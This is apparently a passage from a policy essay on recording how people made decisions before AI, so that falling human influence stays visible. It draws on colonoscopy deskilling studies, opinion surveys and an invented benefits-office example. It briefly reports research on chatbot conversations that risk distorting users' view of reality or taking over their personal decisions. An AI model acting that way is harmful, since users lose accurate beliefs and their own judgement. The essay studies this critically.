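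| How often people appealed, and how often they won | Officials are letting more mistakes through | A change in the cost of appealing |
| How well people performed unaided | They can no longer spot the system's mistakes | Harder cases |

The measures are more informative together. If the time spent on each claim in the invented office fell from 25 minutes to two and successful appeals doubled, better recommendations would be an unlikely explanation. If the time fell and independent reviewers found fewer mistakes, the office might reasonably be pleased. Appeals are a useful check only if they are decided independently. If the same AI system advised the appeal panel, a low reversal rate would be little evidence that the original decisions were right.

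Sienicki and Sienicki's point about reversing the arrangement suggests also recording whether the office could still do the work if it lost the system, and how long it would take to recover. It would also help to keep a sample of the case files, with names removed but the officials' notes and reasons included, because later researchers will have questions that nobody has thought of yet. For example, the boards on which crews in Key West hung fish made it possible to measure the decline of a reef, although the crews did not intend this.

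### Adenomas in Poland

A record of unaided performance from before AI already exists. Budzyń, Romańczyk and colleagues (2025), in *Endoscopist deskilling risk after exposure to artificial intelligence in colonoscopy*, studied 19 experienced doctors at four Polish clinics. In a colonoscopy, a doctor inspects the bowel with a camera and looks for adenomas, growths that can turn into cancer. In late 2021 the clinics introduced an AI system that marks suspected growths on the screen. As part of a trial, the system turned on automatically on some days and stayed off on others.

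The researchers went back through the clinics' notes to compare about three months before the system arrived with about three months after. They left out the first 100 colonoscopies at each clinic after it arrived, to allow for the time doctors needed to get used to it.

| | Colonoscopies | Share in which the doctor found an adenoma |
|---|---|---|
| Before AI | 795 | 28.4% |
| After AI arrived, system off | 648 | 22.4% |
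| After AI arrived, system on | 734 | 25.3% |

The doctors' unaided detection rate fell by 6.0 percentage points (95% confidence interval 1.6 to 10.5), meaning they found adenomas in about 60 fewer patients per 1,000 examined.

The figure from before AI also changes how a manager might interpret the other two. With only the later figures, she would see that doctors found adenomas in 25.3% of patients when they used AI and 22.4% when they didn't, and would probably conclude that the system helped. With the earlier figure, 28.4%, she would see that doctors using AI found adenomas no more often than they used to without it. Neither the gap between 22.4% and 25.3% nor the one between 28.4% and 25.3% is statistically significant, so she shouldn't conclude that AI made the clinics worse. But the earlier figure would give her a good reason to look into it.

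It is less certain that AI caused the fall. The study had no comparison group of doctors who never used the system, so anything else that changed that winter could be responsible. Poland suspended its bowel cancer screening programme on 1 January 2022, which let the clinics take more patients from the waiting list for diagnostic colonoscopies. These rose from 795 to 1,382, and the additional patients may have been less likely to have adenomas. The fall remained after the researchers adjusted for patients' age and sex. But they didn't know why the patient had come in 37% of cases, so they could adjust only roughly for the reason for the visit. *Augmentation or erosion?*, a review of research on AI and clinical reasoning, adds seasonal variation as another possible explanation.

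Detection rates fell most at the two clinics where they had been highest before AI. Budzyń and colleagues note that this could be regression to the mean, in which unusually good results tend to be followed by more ordinary ones. The number of advanced adenomas (the kind more likely to become cancer) found per colonoscopy hardly changed. In their reply to letters about the study, the researchers call it "hypothesis-generating".

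### Later studies found no lasting loss

*Learning and deskilling effects of artificial intelligence in colonoscopy among endoscopists* (Pedersen, Mori and colleagues, 2026) followed 13 Norwegian doctors through 5,013 colonoscopies. Each doctor worked first without AI, then with it, then without it again. The researchers counted how often the doctors found a polyp (a growth on the bowel lining) at least 5 mm across.

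| | Before AI | With AI | After AI |
|---|---|---|---|
| Six experienced doctors | 28.3% | 26.7% | 27.2% |
| Seven less experienced doctors | 31.9% | 39.5% | 36.3% |

AI helped the less experienced doctors while they had it. For both groups, the difference between the first and last periods was not statistically significant. For the experienced doctors, the confidence interval lies between a fall to about 23% and a rise to about 31%, so a loss of up to five percentage points is still possible.

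When researchers measured their unaided performance, the Polish doctors were still using AI on other days, while the Norwegian doctors had stopped using it. Pedersen and colleagues suggest that any loss of skill may fade once doctors stop using AI. That would reconcile the two studies, but they would also be consistent if AI did not cause the decline in Poland.

Okumura, Kudo and colleagues (2025), in *Long-term impact of computer-aided adenoma detection*, followed doctors for three years at one Japanese centre where half of the examination rooms had AI, and found no decline in detection in the rooms without it. Pedersen and colleagues point out that doctors may improve over three years anyway, which could hide a loss of skill. *Bridging the Precancerous Gap in Colorectal Cancer*, a review of AI in bowel cancer detection, calls the evidence on deskilling inconsistent, which seems fair.

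Even a confirmed loss of skill would not necessarily be a loss of influence. *Who's in Charge?* (Sharma, McCain and colleagues, 2026) gives the example of someone who can no longer navigate by the stars but can still get where she wants with GPS. Van de Sande, Sleijfer and colleagues (2025), in a letter with the same title as the Polish study, suggest that doctors may spend less effort on spotting growths because they are paying more attention to other parts of the examination. They think this becomes unsafe when a hospital doesn't preserve the skills it needs when the AI system is unavailable or wrong. Skill also matters to effective influence, because a doctor who can't find an adenoma without help has the authority to overrule the system but is unlikely to notice when it has missed one.

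### What anyone measures now

Sharma and colleagues provide the largest measurement so far of how chatbots might weaken people's judgement. Two of the four researchers work at Anthropic, which makes the chatbot Claude, and the other two also worked on *Gradual Disempowerment*. They used an automated tool to rate 1.5 million conversations with Claude for signs that a user might come to believe something false or let the chatbot make a moral judgement or personal decision for them. In some conversations, users repeatedly asked what to say to a romantic partner and seemed to send the chatbot's words unchanged.

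Severe cases were rare. The most common kind, a serious risk of distorting the user's view of reality, occurred in fewer than one conversation in 1,000. In a separate set of user-rated conversations, moderate or severe cases appeared to become more common between late 2024 and late 2025. The researchers don't know why, and the kind of people who submit ratings may have changed. Users gave these cases a thumbs-up more often than average, so user satisfaction would be a poor warning sign.

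The study mostly measures the potential for a loss of influence, because the researchers could not see what most people did after a conversation. It also has no baseline from before AI. People have long asked friends, priests and advice columnists what to do about their marriages, and some of them presumably did exactly as they were told. Nobody recorded how often that happened, so it's unclear whether chatbots have made people defer more or have only changed whom they defer to.

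Companies also publish figures about their own work. Google DeepMind reported that about 88% of its code changes still needed a human to steer or contribute, according to Decrypt's *Google Says AI Isn't Building Itself Yet* (October 2026). AI already wrote most of the company's production code by then. The figure is useful because the company could measure it again every year, but steering can mean anything from designing a change to approving it at a glance. By this measure, officials in the invented benefits office would have contributed to 100% of claims in both years.

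There does not seem to be a general index of how many decisions people have delegated to AI. Kulveit and colleagues propose several measures that could form part of one:

- the fraction of major corporate decisions that AI systems mainly make, and how much money AI systems spend unsupervised
- AI's share of GDP, counted separately from labour and capital
- the proportion of widely read or watched material that people mainly create
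- the complexity of legislation, and the role of AI in courts, policymaking and security forces

Some of the proposed measures would be easy to extend into the past. Old laws survive, so researchers could measure their complexity today. A related economic series, labour's share of US GDP, goes back more than a century and has stayed around 60%. But several of the measures count what AI does, and before AI they were zero. We can know that AI systems made none of a company's major decisions in 2010 without knowing how carefully its directors made them. If AI's share of the company's major decisions rose from 0% to 40%, that would show that AI had spread, but the company would need older evidence about its directors to judge what it had lost.

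Doctors have made narrower proposals that would be easier to carry out. Van de Sande and colleagues want hospitals to audit performance with and without AI as separate indicators, and to schedule regular work with the system switched off. In another letter about the Polish study, Levartovsky and Kopylov call for long-term studies of young doctors who work with AI. A benefits office or a court could do the same, but it would first have to agree on what counts as a good decision, because few kinds of judgement have an accepted measure of performance as colonoscopy does.

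### Why the record will be incomplete

Software was shaping decisions long before chatbots. Lenders have used credit scores for decades, and Kulveit and colleagues mention the algorithms that already recommend products, trade shares and organise deliveries. Programming was also partly automated before AI. Google engineers wrote in 2016 that automated systems made about 24,000 changes to the company's shared code on a typical working day, compared with 16,000 by people. The Polish clinics introduced their AI system on a clear date, but many workplaces have added one tool after another, so any starting date would be partly arbitrary, as it is for fish stocks. An accurate record would list the software and scoring rules people already used rather than describe their decisions as unaided.

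Many of the most useful facts were never written down. Organisations usually keep the outcome of a decision, and often the name of whoever signed it, but they have less reason to record how long that person thought or which alternatives they rejected. An office can count departures from a recommendation only if it kept both the recommendation and the final decision. Even the Polish clinics, which had unusually good data, could not supply the time doctors spent inspecting the bowel as they withdrew the camera, which would have helped to show whether the doctors had become less thorough. Retired officials could describe how they used to work, but people misremember gradual change, and some would probably judge their past work more favourably than an auditor would have.

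Offices could start measuring these things now, but this might change how people behave. Officials who know that someone is counting how often they depart from recommendations may reject a few sound ones to look independent. Timing every decision would also be close surveillance of staff, who might reasonably object. Measuring a random sample of cases and publishing results for the whole office would reduce both problems but not remove them.

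The shortage of people unaffected by AI may be the hardest problem to overcome. Researchers normally test a system by comparing people who use it with people who don't. Budzyń and colleagues warn that in some trials of AI for colonoscopy, the doctors working without AI may already have become worse at the procedure from using AI at other times. The trials would then exaggerate the benefit, just as the later Polish figures might have misled the manager. People who refuse to use AI are a poor substitute, because they may differ from their colleagues in other ways.

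The Norwegian study avoided this problem by measuring each doctor before they used the system. That method won't work for a doctor who trains with AI from the start, because she has no earlier baseline. An old record of other doctors would still show what people once achieved without AI, but not how well she would have done. It is probably too late to make such a record for programmers. Offices that have not yet adopted AI could still make one, even if their staff have relied on older software for years.

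## Would that record keep expectations of human influence from falling?

No published study appears to have shown people a record of how much humans used to decide and then measured how much delegation to AI they would accept. Any prediction about the effect of such a record is therefore an inference from research on fish, woods and weather, and from AI surveys and experiments that did not show people one.

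### The nearest experiment

Tariq, Fugelsang and Koehler (2025), in *Using conventional framing to offset bias against algorithmic errors*, tested whether people judge a decision-maker by what they believe is usual. They told 594 Americans about a college that reviewed applications with either human admissions officers or an algorithm. Participants learned that the usual method had been in place for ten years, that 85% of the field used it and that the system depended on it. In a test, either an officer or the algorithm then missed 16 of 30 students who had failed to graduate. Participants chose which of the two the state should use in future. A second study, with 605 people, used a similar story about a company checking loudspeakers for faults.

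| Share who still recommended whichever made the mistakes | Humans usual | Algorithms usual |
|---|---|---|
| Admissions officer | 55% | 18% |
| Admissions algorithm | 11% | 19% |
| Human sound analyst | 48% | 7% |
| Sound-checking algorithm | 6% | 31% |

The human made the same mistakes in both columns, but people were far less forgiving when they thought algorithms were normal. If this also happens outside the experiment, people will become less tolerant of human error as AI spreads, and may not notice that their standard has changed.

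The experiment can't show whether a record would keep these expectations from falling. It combined ten years of past use with present popularity and dependence, so the effect of history alone is unknown. Participants also were never told that humans had done the job before the algorithm took over, which is the information a record would provide. In a direct test, all participants would learn that an algorithm now handles most cases, and a random half would also learn how humans used to handle them.

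### Which decisions people want left to humans

Recent surveys show that expectations of human influence are still high, at least in the United States. Rutgers' *Americans Use Artificial Intelligence, but They Don’t Want It in Charge* reports on 5,154 adults surveyed in July 2026. Quinnipiac University Poll's *The Age of Artificial Intelligence* (2026) covers 1,397 adults. Axios' *Most Americans don't want AI doing everything* (2025) describes a Pew Research Center survey.

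| Decision | What people want | Source |
|---|---|---|
| Hiring | Under 10% would give AI the final say; 34% would let it assist | Rutgers |
| Parole | Under 10% would give AI the final say; 26% would let it assist | Rutgers |
| Reading medical scans, if AI were proven more accurate | 81% want AI and a human, 14% a human alone, 3% AI alone | Quinnipiac University Poll |
| Governing the country | 60% oppose any role for AI | Axios |

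More than 73% of 2,122 adults told Johns Hopkins University researchers that they wanted a legal right to deal with a real person in medicine, courts, schools and benefits offices, according to The Independent's *Hate talking to AI customer support?* (2026).

If the baseline had already shifted, young adults should be more willing than older adults to hand decisions over to AI. There is little sign of this. In the Quinnipiac poll, 85% of the youngest adults wanted both AI and a human to read their scans, as did 83% of baby boomers. The figure for people over 80 was 71%, but 12% of them gave no answer. Younger adults were slightly more willing to work for an AI supervisor, though about 80% of them still refused. They were more pessimistic than older people about AI's effect on government services. In the Annenberg Public Policy Center's *Artificial Intelligence* (2026), 36% of adults under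 30 expected AI to make these services less effective and 20% expected an improvement, compared with 22% and 24% of people over 65.

Several surveys have asked the same questions more than once, so they can show whether expectations are changing. Baumann, Urman and colleagues (2025), in *Reduced AI Acceptance After the Generative AI Boom*, surveyed about 1,500 Swiss adults in early 2022, before ChatGPT launched, and a similar number in mid-2023. They asked who should make seven kinds of decision, including medical diagnoses, hiring and the release of prisoners. The share of answers that left the decision to humans alone rose from 18% to 26%. In both years, people aged 40 to 64 wanted slightly more human control than people under 40, while those aged 65 and over did not differ significantly from the under-40s.

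American surveys mostly show the same trend. In SSRS's polling for Ohio State University's medical centre, the share of people open to AI in their own care fell from 52% in 2024 to 42% in January 2026. Gallup's *Americans Cool Toward AI* (2026) reports that 47% of adults under 30 think AI does more harm than good, up from 30% in 2023. But Americans have become less likely to think AI gives worse medical or financial advice than people do.

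The shift so far has been towards wanting more human control. The public has noticed AI, and just over half of the people in the Quinnipiac poll said it was developing faster than they expected. A baseline usually slips when people don't notice a change, which is more likely to happen later, once AI is a routine part of every office. It is also too early to look for generational amnesia, because an 18-year-old surveyed in 2026 was about 14 when ChatGPT came out.

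People may already act differently from how they say they want to. In Washington AI Network's *New Survey on AI of 1,500+ U.S. Adults Finds a Sharp Divide* (2026), 58% of daily users had acted on AI advice in the past week without checking it elsewhere. The advice could have been anything from a recipe to a diagnosis. *The social consequences of AI delegation* (2026) concludes that studies have not yet established that people widely adopt AI recommendations in important decisions with little thought of their own.

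The surveys also mostly measure attitudes toward formal influence. An official's signature would presumably satisfy someone who wants a human to make the final decision on parole, even if the official agreed with the AI system every time. Support for human control could therefore stay at 90% even if humans no longer had any effective influence.

### Why a record might hold

That gap is the best reason to keep a record. Kulveit and colleagues describe a future in which people lose economic influence during a boom, and growth hides the loss. They also expect firms and workers to stop investing in skills that AI may soon replace. Someone looking only at that year's output, or at the number of human signatures, would see nothing wrong. A record of how officials used to decide would give her something to compare with the present.

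Some of the entries could record yes-or-no answers to questions that claimants already care about, such as whether a person read the file before refusing the claim and whether a person heard the appeal. In the lake experiment, this kind of record made a slow change easier to see.

Auditors and legislators can also use such questions. The EU's AI Act requires developers to design high-risk systems so that people can oversee them effectively, but Baumann and colleagues point out that it describes this oversight only in general terms. Figures from before AI could help fill in the details, such as how long a competent official needs to review a case.

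Many people want at least some of this information. In Pew Research Center's *Americans want transparency when AI is used in their healthcare* (2026), 72% of adults said it was extremely or very important that a doctor tell them when using AI in their care. Pew did not ask whether they would also want to know how doctors worked before AI.

### Why people might discount it

A fall in human involvement can be an improvement, whereas few people see a fall in fish stocks as one. Human decisions were often slow, biased or wrong. Suppose independent reviewers found that the invented benefits office wrongly refused 60 of every 1,000 claims before AI and 20 afterwards. A claimant who learned this might be glad that officials now decide less, and it would be odd to call her judgement a shifted baseline that needs correcting.

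Tariq and colleagues begin their paper with a joke by the writer Douglas Adams, that whatever is in the world when you are born is normal, and anything invented after you turn 30 is the end of civilisation until it has been around for ten years and turns out to be all right. Pauly described almost the same process, but he thought the older generation was right about the fish, whereas Adams thought it was wrong about technology. A record of human involvement in a benefits office can't show which view is right there. It would also have to cover the quality of the decisions, and an accurate record of quality might persuade people to delegate more.

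The record seems least likely to keep expectations from falling among people who already distrust human judgement. *Trust in AI emerges from distrust in humans* (2025), a small exploratory study, found that in three situations people were more likely to choose AI guidance if they had less trust in priests, peers or other adults. For such people, an old case file full of an official's prejudices would confirm what they suspected. But most people in the Quinnipiac poll wanted a human to help read their scans even if AI were proven to be more accurate. The question was hypothetical, and they might answer differently after ten years of reliable AI diagnoses.

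A record of rising delegation might also encourage people to join the trend, as with dynamic norms. Kornowicz, Pape and Thommes (2025), in *Would I regret being different?*, asked 245 people in Britain to imagine being a new employee at a consulting firm. The employee saw whether colleagues usually asked an AI tool or a senior analyst for help, then asked one of the two and produced a report that the client disliked. Participants rated their regret from 1 to 5.

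When asking the analyst was normal, people who had used AI regretted it about 1.1 points more than people who had asked the analyst. When using AI was normal, the gap was only about 0.6 points. The norm weakened the aversion to AI without reversing it. Kornowicz and colleagues based their study on an earlier one by Bogard and Shu, which did find a reversal. Both studies concern what is normal now, but a record that starts when hardly anyone used AI would also show how quickly the norm had changed. Nobody has tested whether seeing this change makes delegation more attractive or more worrying.

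Some people will have no memory that a record could bring back. *Skill erosion, individual memory and the reversibility of AI adoption* (2026) compares two people who use AI in the same way today. One has just started and still has the expertise from years of independent work, while the other has used AI for a long time and lost it. Someone who trained with AI from the start may never have had that expertise. *AI Agents Push Humans Out of the Loop* (2026) warns that such users may never develop the skills they need to step in when a system fails.

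A record of unaided decisions reminds the first person of something she can still do, while for the third it describes other people's work. It could still be useful to the third person, since young fishers on Curaçao and Bonaire knew about catches they had never seen. But those fishers were learning from people who remembered the catches, and an official who trains in 2040 may have no colleague who ever decided a claim alone.

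### What if the record is about the power to object?

A record could also document people's power to contest and reverse decisions. It could show whether a claimant could reach someone with the authority to change the outcome, how often that person changed it, and whether the office could stop using a system that had gone wrong. If the AI system makes fewer mistakes than officials did, there is good reason to have fewer human decisions, but that doesn't help a wrongly refused claimant who has nobody to appeal to.

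This power can be useful even when the people who hear appeals are less accurate than the machine. Suppose an AI system decides 1,000 claims and gets 20 wrong, so it is 98% accurate. Ten of the people it wronged appeal, as do 40 people whose claims it decided correctly. A human panel that is right 90% of the time would correct nine of the mistakes and wrongly reverse four good decisions, so total mistakes would fall from 20 to 15. The panel helps because people who appeal are much more likely than average to have a good case.

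In general, with a panel that is right a fraction *p* of the time:

mistakes removed = (*p* × justified appeals) − ((1 − *p*) × unjustified appeals)

Judged by accuracy alone, appeals would do more harm than good if the machine became good enough. If it made only two mistakes, and both of those claimants appealed along with the same 40 others, the panel would correct about two mistakes and introduce four new ones.

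People would still have a reason to keep the power to object. Accuracy in this example means applying the eligibility rules correctly, so a perfectly accurate system could still apply a rule that people consider unfair. The public also seems to value having some control. Pew Research Center's *Many Americans don’t think they have a say whether AI is used* found that many would like more of a say over AI in their healthcare. But wanting a say over their own treatment does not show that people would defend an appeals system they never expect to use.

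A right to object also depends on people being able to exercise it. Sahoo (2026), in *Policy Myopia as a Mechanism of Gradual Disempowerment in Post-AGI Governance*, argues that procedures for contesting decisions need auditors and experts, whose skills fade as institutions rely more on AI. In his simulation, human capacity falls past the point of recovery in 15 to 20 years without safeguards, and in 25 to 35 years with safeguards that include a way to contest decisions. The model is speculative, so these figures are weak evidence of how fast this would happen, or whether it would happen at all. The underlying point is still reasonable, because a panel that asks the same AI system for advice, or has forgotten how to assess a claim, cannot provide a meaningful appeal.

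The rate of appeals before AI may also be a poor target, since long forms and distant hearings may have kept many claimants from appealing. In that case, the record would be most useful for showing that human officials could reverse decisions and what they needed to do so.

### Three uses in one benefits office

Suppose the benefits office has good records from 2022, its last year before AI. It could put them in a public exhibit, publish an annual report comparing each year with 2022, or use them to help legislators write a legal minimum.

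| Use | Most likely result | Confidence |
|---|---|---|
| Public exhibit | Visitors learn how officials used to decide, but most don't change what they accept for long | Fairly high that lasting effects would be small; low on their direction |
| Annual report against 2022 | Managers and auditors can still see the change after staff have forgotten it | Fairly high for this; low that it would change decisions by itself |
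| Legal minimum | Officials keep the required role until someone changes the law | High for formal influence; low for effective influence |

The exhibit might include an old case file with the official's notes in the margins and a recording of a retired official explaining a difficult decision. Visitors would probably learn something, but the effect on their standards is harder to predict. Seeing the Trossachs maps made people readier for change without clearly making them want the past back, and some visitors might admire the new system's speed. Most residents would never visit, and those who did would deal with the modern office afterwards.

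The annual report would repeat the comparison, and it could reach managers when they were deciding how to run the office. Here is what it might contain in 2032:

| Invented figures | 2022 | 2031 | 2032 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Refusals where an official read the file first | 100% | 63% | 60% |
| Wrong decisions per 1,000 claims | 60 | 21 | 20 |
| Appeals decided by a person | 100% | 82% | 80% |

Little has changed since 2031, but since 2022 officials have stopped reading two in five refusals before the office issues them, and one appeal in five no longer reaches a person. A manager could fairly defend the change in refusals by pointing to the fall in wrong decisions. The change in appeals needs a separate defence, which is a good reason to report it separately.

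The fixed year would keep the baseline from shifting as staff came and went, but it would not make anyone act on the comparison. Global temperature is still compared with a pre-industrial reference, and warming has continued. Similarly, an office under pressure to cut costs could publish an accurate account of its own decline every year without reversing it. The report would probably have more influence if the office had to explain any large departure from 2022 to a body that could reject its plans.

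A legal minimum would apply whether or not anyone read a report. The law could require an official to read the file before any refusal, and give every claimant an appeal to a person with the power to reverse it. The American ruling on phone searches kept protecting people after it had stopped affecting how much privacy they expected, and this law could likewise protect claimants who had never heard of it. But the law could also lose public support, which would make it easier for a government that wanted to save money to weaken or repeal it.

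The weakness of a law requiring human review is that officials can comply without exercising any judgement. An official who opens each file for ten seconds has arguably read it. *AI Agents Push Humans Out of the Loop* cites an irony of automation that the psychologist Lisanne Bainbridge described in 1983: the more a system does, the less prepared its operator is to take over. The law could run into this problem if it gives officials no practice at deciding.

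Having people make decisions before they see the AI's answer might help. eWeek's *85% Reject an AI Boss* describes a medical study in which 26.7% of people preferred that the doctor make a diagnosis before consulting AI for a second opinion. Only 7.8% preferred that AI make the diagnosis and a doctor check it afterwards. A benefits law could require officials to decide a random sample of claims before seeing the AI system's recommendation. This would keep them in practice, but it would take staff time, and no one has tested whether a small sample is enough to maintain their skills.
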